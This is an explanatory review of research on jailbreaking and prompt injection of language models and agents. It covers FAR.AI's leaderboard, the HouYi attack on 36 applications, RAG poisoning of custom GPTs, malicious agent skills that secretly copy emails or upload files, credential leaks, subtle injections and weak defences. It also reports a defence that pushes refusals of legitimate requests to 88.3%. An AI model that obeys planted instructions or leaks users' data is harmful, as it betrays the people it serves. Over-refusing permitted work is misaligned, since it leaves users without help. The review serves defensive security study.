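The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on leading models from four companies and found large differences in how well they resisted. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that a search with their tools would cost more than $14,000. They held back some attacks, so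 these two models may be weaker than the results suggest. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that searches guided by experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as random searches did.

A model without a known universal jailbreak can still fail on individual requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

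Developers now test against such attackers themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models, even though the attackers differed from those used in training. The company ran the test without the public product's additional filters, so it measures the model's own resistance. These are a developer's results for its own model, but the test is much more demanding than an average over queries.

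In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Like MasterKey, it automates work that previously took a skilled person, so the number of hours an expert needs to break a system may soon stop being a good measure of its safety.

Davies estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users can switch off any separate filter and cheaply train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but further training could still undo the protection.

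## What goes wrong when a model is built into an application?

Products built on LLMs are open to prompt injection because the developer's instructions and the user's input reach the model as one text. In June 2023, Li and his co-authors exploited this weakness in 31 of 36 products with a tool called HouYi. Most leading models now resist crude attacks, but subtler ones still often work. Successful attacks can also do more harm now, because many products are agents that can run commands and use passwords.

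### Why applications are exposed

A recruiter's software might ask a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job and paste the CV below the question. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. David C gives this example of indirect prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can put markers between the trusted and untrusted text. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that the model still processes everything as one sequence, so an outsider's text can pass for the developer's.

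*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the HouYi attack, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types punctuation that closes the data field early, the database treats the rest of the entry as part of the command. HouYi is similarly meant to make a model treat part of the user's input as a new instruction rather than as material to work on.

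Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. SQL has a fixed syntax, and a programmer can use a parameterised query to keep the data separate from the command, so the database never executes the data. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. No punctuation mark reliably ends an instruction in English, and an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly, so a developer cannot neutralise or ban every dangerous wording. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

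### What HouYi found

The HouYi team first ran a pilot on ten commercial products: two each of chatbots, writing assistants, coding assistants, business tools and creative tools. They tried three known kinds of attack with three simple requests, five times each. They reported partial success on two products, though their results table marks successes on three. Even two is an overstatement, because two of the three were chatbots that answered simple questions, as they are designed to do. The third was a web-design tool that put the requested words into a piece of web code.

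The ordinary design of most of the products protected them. Some treated user input as material to analyse, so a decision-making assistant listed the pros and cons of an injected instruction instead of following it. Others displayed only answers in a certain format, or worked in several steps with a time limit, so a manipulated answer might never appear on screen.

HouYi infers what a product does from its documentation and normal replies, has a model write an attack tailored to it, and revises the attack if the product's reply shows that it failed. Liu and colleagues tested HouYi on the ten pilot products and 26 others. They set five tasks: revealing the developer's instructions, writing a short program, adding a word to the reply, writing a spam email and persuading users to give their ages. They made five attempts at each task and called a product vulnerable if any attempt at any task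 succeeded.

By that rule, 31 of the 36 products (86.1%) were vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the flaw, and three of them, Notion, Parea and Writesonic, let the researchers name them. The paper describes a potential effect on millions of people because Notion had over 20 million users. It does not report that anyone was harmed.

Of the five products that resisted the attack, three used models specialised in a narrow task, such as customer service, instead of a general-purpose LLM. A fourth extensively parsed and reformatted the model's output before showing it. The fifth combined an LLM with a text-to-speech model, and the authors suggest that a more carefully designed attack might have worked on it.

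### How much do the 31 successes prove?

Requiring only one success in 25 attempts hardly affects the count. On 27 of the 31 products, every attempt succeeded at every task that applied, and each of the other four failed at least four of the tasks.

The choice of tasks is a bigger weakness. A sorting program is harmless, and a general chatbot that writes one, like those in the pilot, is doing its job. A writing assistant that produces a promotional email is doing its job too. Revealing the developer's instructions is a clearer failure, and 13 products did this. The researchers marked the task as not applicable to the other 18, some of which may have had no hidden instructions. A model can also make up instructions when asked for them, so the team needed the vendors to confirm its findings.

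Stolen instructions can help a competitor copy a product. Writesonic's assistant revealed instructions that included always presenting the company's products as the best choice. The researchers used these to build an imitation and found its answers strikingly similar to the original's. But the one question they quote is about the capital of the United States, which almost any model would answer the same way. The developers did confirm the leak and its potential implications.

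An attacker can also use the developer's paid model for free. Parea, a free tool that improves users' prompts, ran on GPT-3.5. The authors estimated its possible loss as follows:

90,000 tokens a minute × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes = $259.20 a day

This is a worst case, since it assumes that attackers abuse the product at that rate around the clock and the developer does nothing to stop them. The paper also mentions losses of millions of dollars. At $259.20 a day each, all 31 products would lose about $2.9 million in a year of constant abuse.

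Liu and colleagues also tried six defences, including a warning in the developer's instructions, a "sandwich" that places the user's input between two sets of instructions, and a second model that screens the input. They report that HouYi could get past these measures but give no success rates, so the paper does not show whether a given defence stopped most attacks or none.

Suri and McCrae (2025) reused HouYi in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* and found its automatic scoring "costly and often inaccurate". This casts little doubt on the 31 successes, because the original team checked its results by hand. But inaccurate scoring can make the tool discard an attack that works, so HouYi may have missed weaknesses in the products where its attacks failed.

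Their results support the idea that specialised models are harder to hijack. They trained three small models only to summarise product reviews, then attacked each with 144 injections. Between 10% and 25% succeeded, whereas all 144 succeeded against a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the same reviews. The small models' summaries scored much worse than GPT-3.5's, but the comparison favours GPT-3.5 because it had also written the reference summaries.

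### Documents that undermine refusals

HouYi's attacks came through the user's input. In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to jailbreak a model through documents instead. OpenAI lets people create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded files. When a user asks a question, the model looks up relevant passages in the files and uses them in its answer. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and *PANDORA* calls the attack RAG poisoning.

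They created four custom GPTs, one each for adult content, harmful or abusive content, privacy violations and illegal activities, and gave them documents containing forbidden material. They judged the answers by hand and counted only relevant, detailed ones. On average, the custom GPTs gave forbidden answers in 64.3% of tests with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4, compared with only 3.0% and 1.0% for direct questions to ChatGPT. With GPT-4, the custom GPTs' rate ranged from 19% for adult content to 56% for privacy violations.

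The authors argue that the filters of the time checked what users typed but not what the model retrieved. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the authors also wrote the custom GPTs' instructions and did not test their effect separately from that of the documents. They compared the attack with plain questions, so the results do not show that poisoned documents work better than ordinary jailbreak prompts. Some answers may simply have repeated what the researchers had uploaded, though that still matters if the creator shares the custom GPT with others.

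Deng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and leave defences for future work. They give the number of tests per category as 50 in one place and 100 in another. The second is more likely, since 50 tests could not produce an odd-numbered percentage such as 41%.

### Malicious and leaky agent skills

An agent skill is a package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that gives an AI agent a new ability. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, and public registries soon listed tens of thousands. The instructions become part of the text the model works from, and the scripts run with the user's own privileges. An attacker can therefore do harm by getting someone to install a malicious skill, without breaking into anything.

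Li co-wrote three large studies of skills in 2026, and their headline figures differ greatly because the studies count different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. Their definition covers carelessness and risky habits as well as malice, so a skill can count as vulnerable just for not specifying which version of another program it needs. Security-testing skills had the highest rate, 67.4%, but many of their legitimate functions look like attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues thought 5.2% of all skills had flaws serious enough to suggest malicious intent.

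Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for malicious ones. They picked out 4,287 that looked suspicious and ran them in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original set.

This is a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers later examined 413 of the unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed and 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired. If every such trigger concealed an attack, about 4% of all skills would be malicious, but the study does not establish that.

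Most of the 157 skills were built to steal data, typically by downloading and running code from elsewhere. A smaller group used written instructions to subvert the agent. One email skill had the agent send an attacker a hidden copy of every message without telling the user. Another copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly but added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files.

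The plain-language instruction files contained 84.2% of the flaws, where a scanner that checks only code would miss them. However, a single actor had published 85 of the skills, each impersonating a different brand, and these contained 58.5% of the flaws. The 84.2% figure may therefore reflect one campaign more than attackers in general. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar concentration among 703 malicious skills from another registry, ClawHub, where 86.3% used the same trick of requiring a fake piece of software. The registries in the earlier study removed all 157 skills that the researchers reported.

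Skills can also leak secrets by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials such as passwords and access keys. They attributed 437 to negligence and 83 to malice. The malicious skills made up 0.49% of the sample, about three times the share in the February study, perhaps partly because this sample included skills that were no longer active.

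Debugging code was the main cause of accidental leaks, accounting for 73.5% of the issues in the negligent skills. Programmers often have a script print a password or key to check that it works, then forget to remove the line. An agent's software passes the script's output to the model, and anyone who can influence the model may be able to extract the secret. These leaks are hard to find because in 76.3% of the 520 skills, the researchers could see the problem only by considering the instructions and the code together.

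Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the skills leaked in normal use, but this is hard to reconcile with their test results. They classified 237 skills as behaving normally until given material that contained an injected instruction. So prompt injection seems to have turned careless code into an actual leak in nearly half of the affected skills.

After the researchers reported their findings, the marketplace removed all the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where a credential was written into the skill. But people copy skills freely, and the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. The owner of a leaked credential therefore has to cancel it as well as delete it from the original skill.

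### Prompt injection in late 2026

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested how well seven recent models resist instructions hidden in documents. Standard attacks ask for something unrelated to the user's task, such as an advertisement. The researchers added attacks that keep most of a correct answer but change a detail or add something harmful. If the user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., the attacker tries to change the time to 11 a.m. or add the organiser's private phone number. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

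| Model | Standard attack | Subtle error | Subtle harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Meta-SecAlign was trained to resist prompt injection, yet attacks using subtle errors succeeded more than ten times as often as standard attacks. A good score on standard tests is therefore weak evidence of safety. The pattern was similar when the models acted as agents. Standard attacks succeeded up to 6.3% of the time, subtle errors up to 43.4% and subtle harm up to 21.1%.

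The rates for real products could be lower or higher than these. The researchers turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low, and they added no outside defences, both of which may have made the attacks easier. But they used the same attacks on every model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them.

Small open-weight models did far worse in an April 2026 study, *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*. Zhu, Dong and colleagues had nine of them act as banking agents in a simulation, and injected instructions hijacked them in 82% to 100% of cases. Six common defences barely helped. One of them, the sandwich defence that the HouYi team had tried, made the most resistant model slightly easier to hijack. A detector that monitors the model's internal activity was more promising, but it requires access to that activity.

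Wang and colleagues tested eight of the more elaborate defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that restrict an agent's actions tripled the running cost or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Others do well in standard tests because they make the agent ignore what it reads, but many real tasks depend on that information.

*CredLeakBench* (October 2026) found a similar trade-off when it tested agents with phishing messages, which try to trick the recipient into giving up a password. Every model leaked credentials. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked them in 31.2% of cases when someone had explicitly asked the agent to log in somewhere, and in 1.8% when nobody had. But between those two conditions, its rate of refusing legitimate requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

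David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage. Ordinary code should restrict what the agent can do, so that its safety does not depend on the model's judgement. While the model processes text from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than that outsider. This rule could stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but it would not stop the email from putting the wrong time in an announcement.
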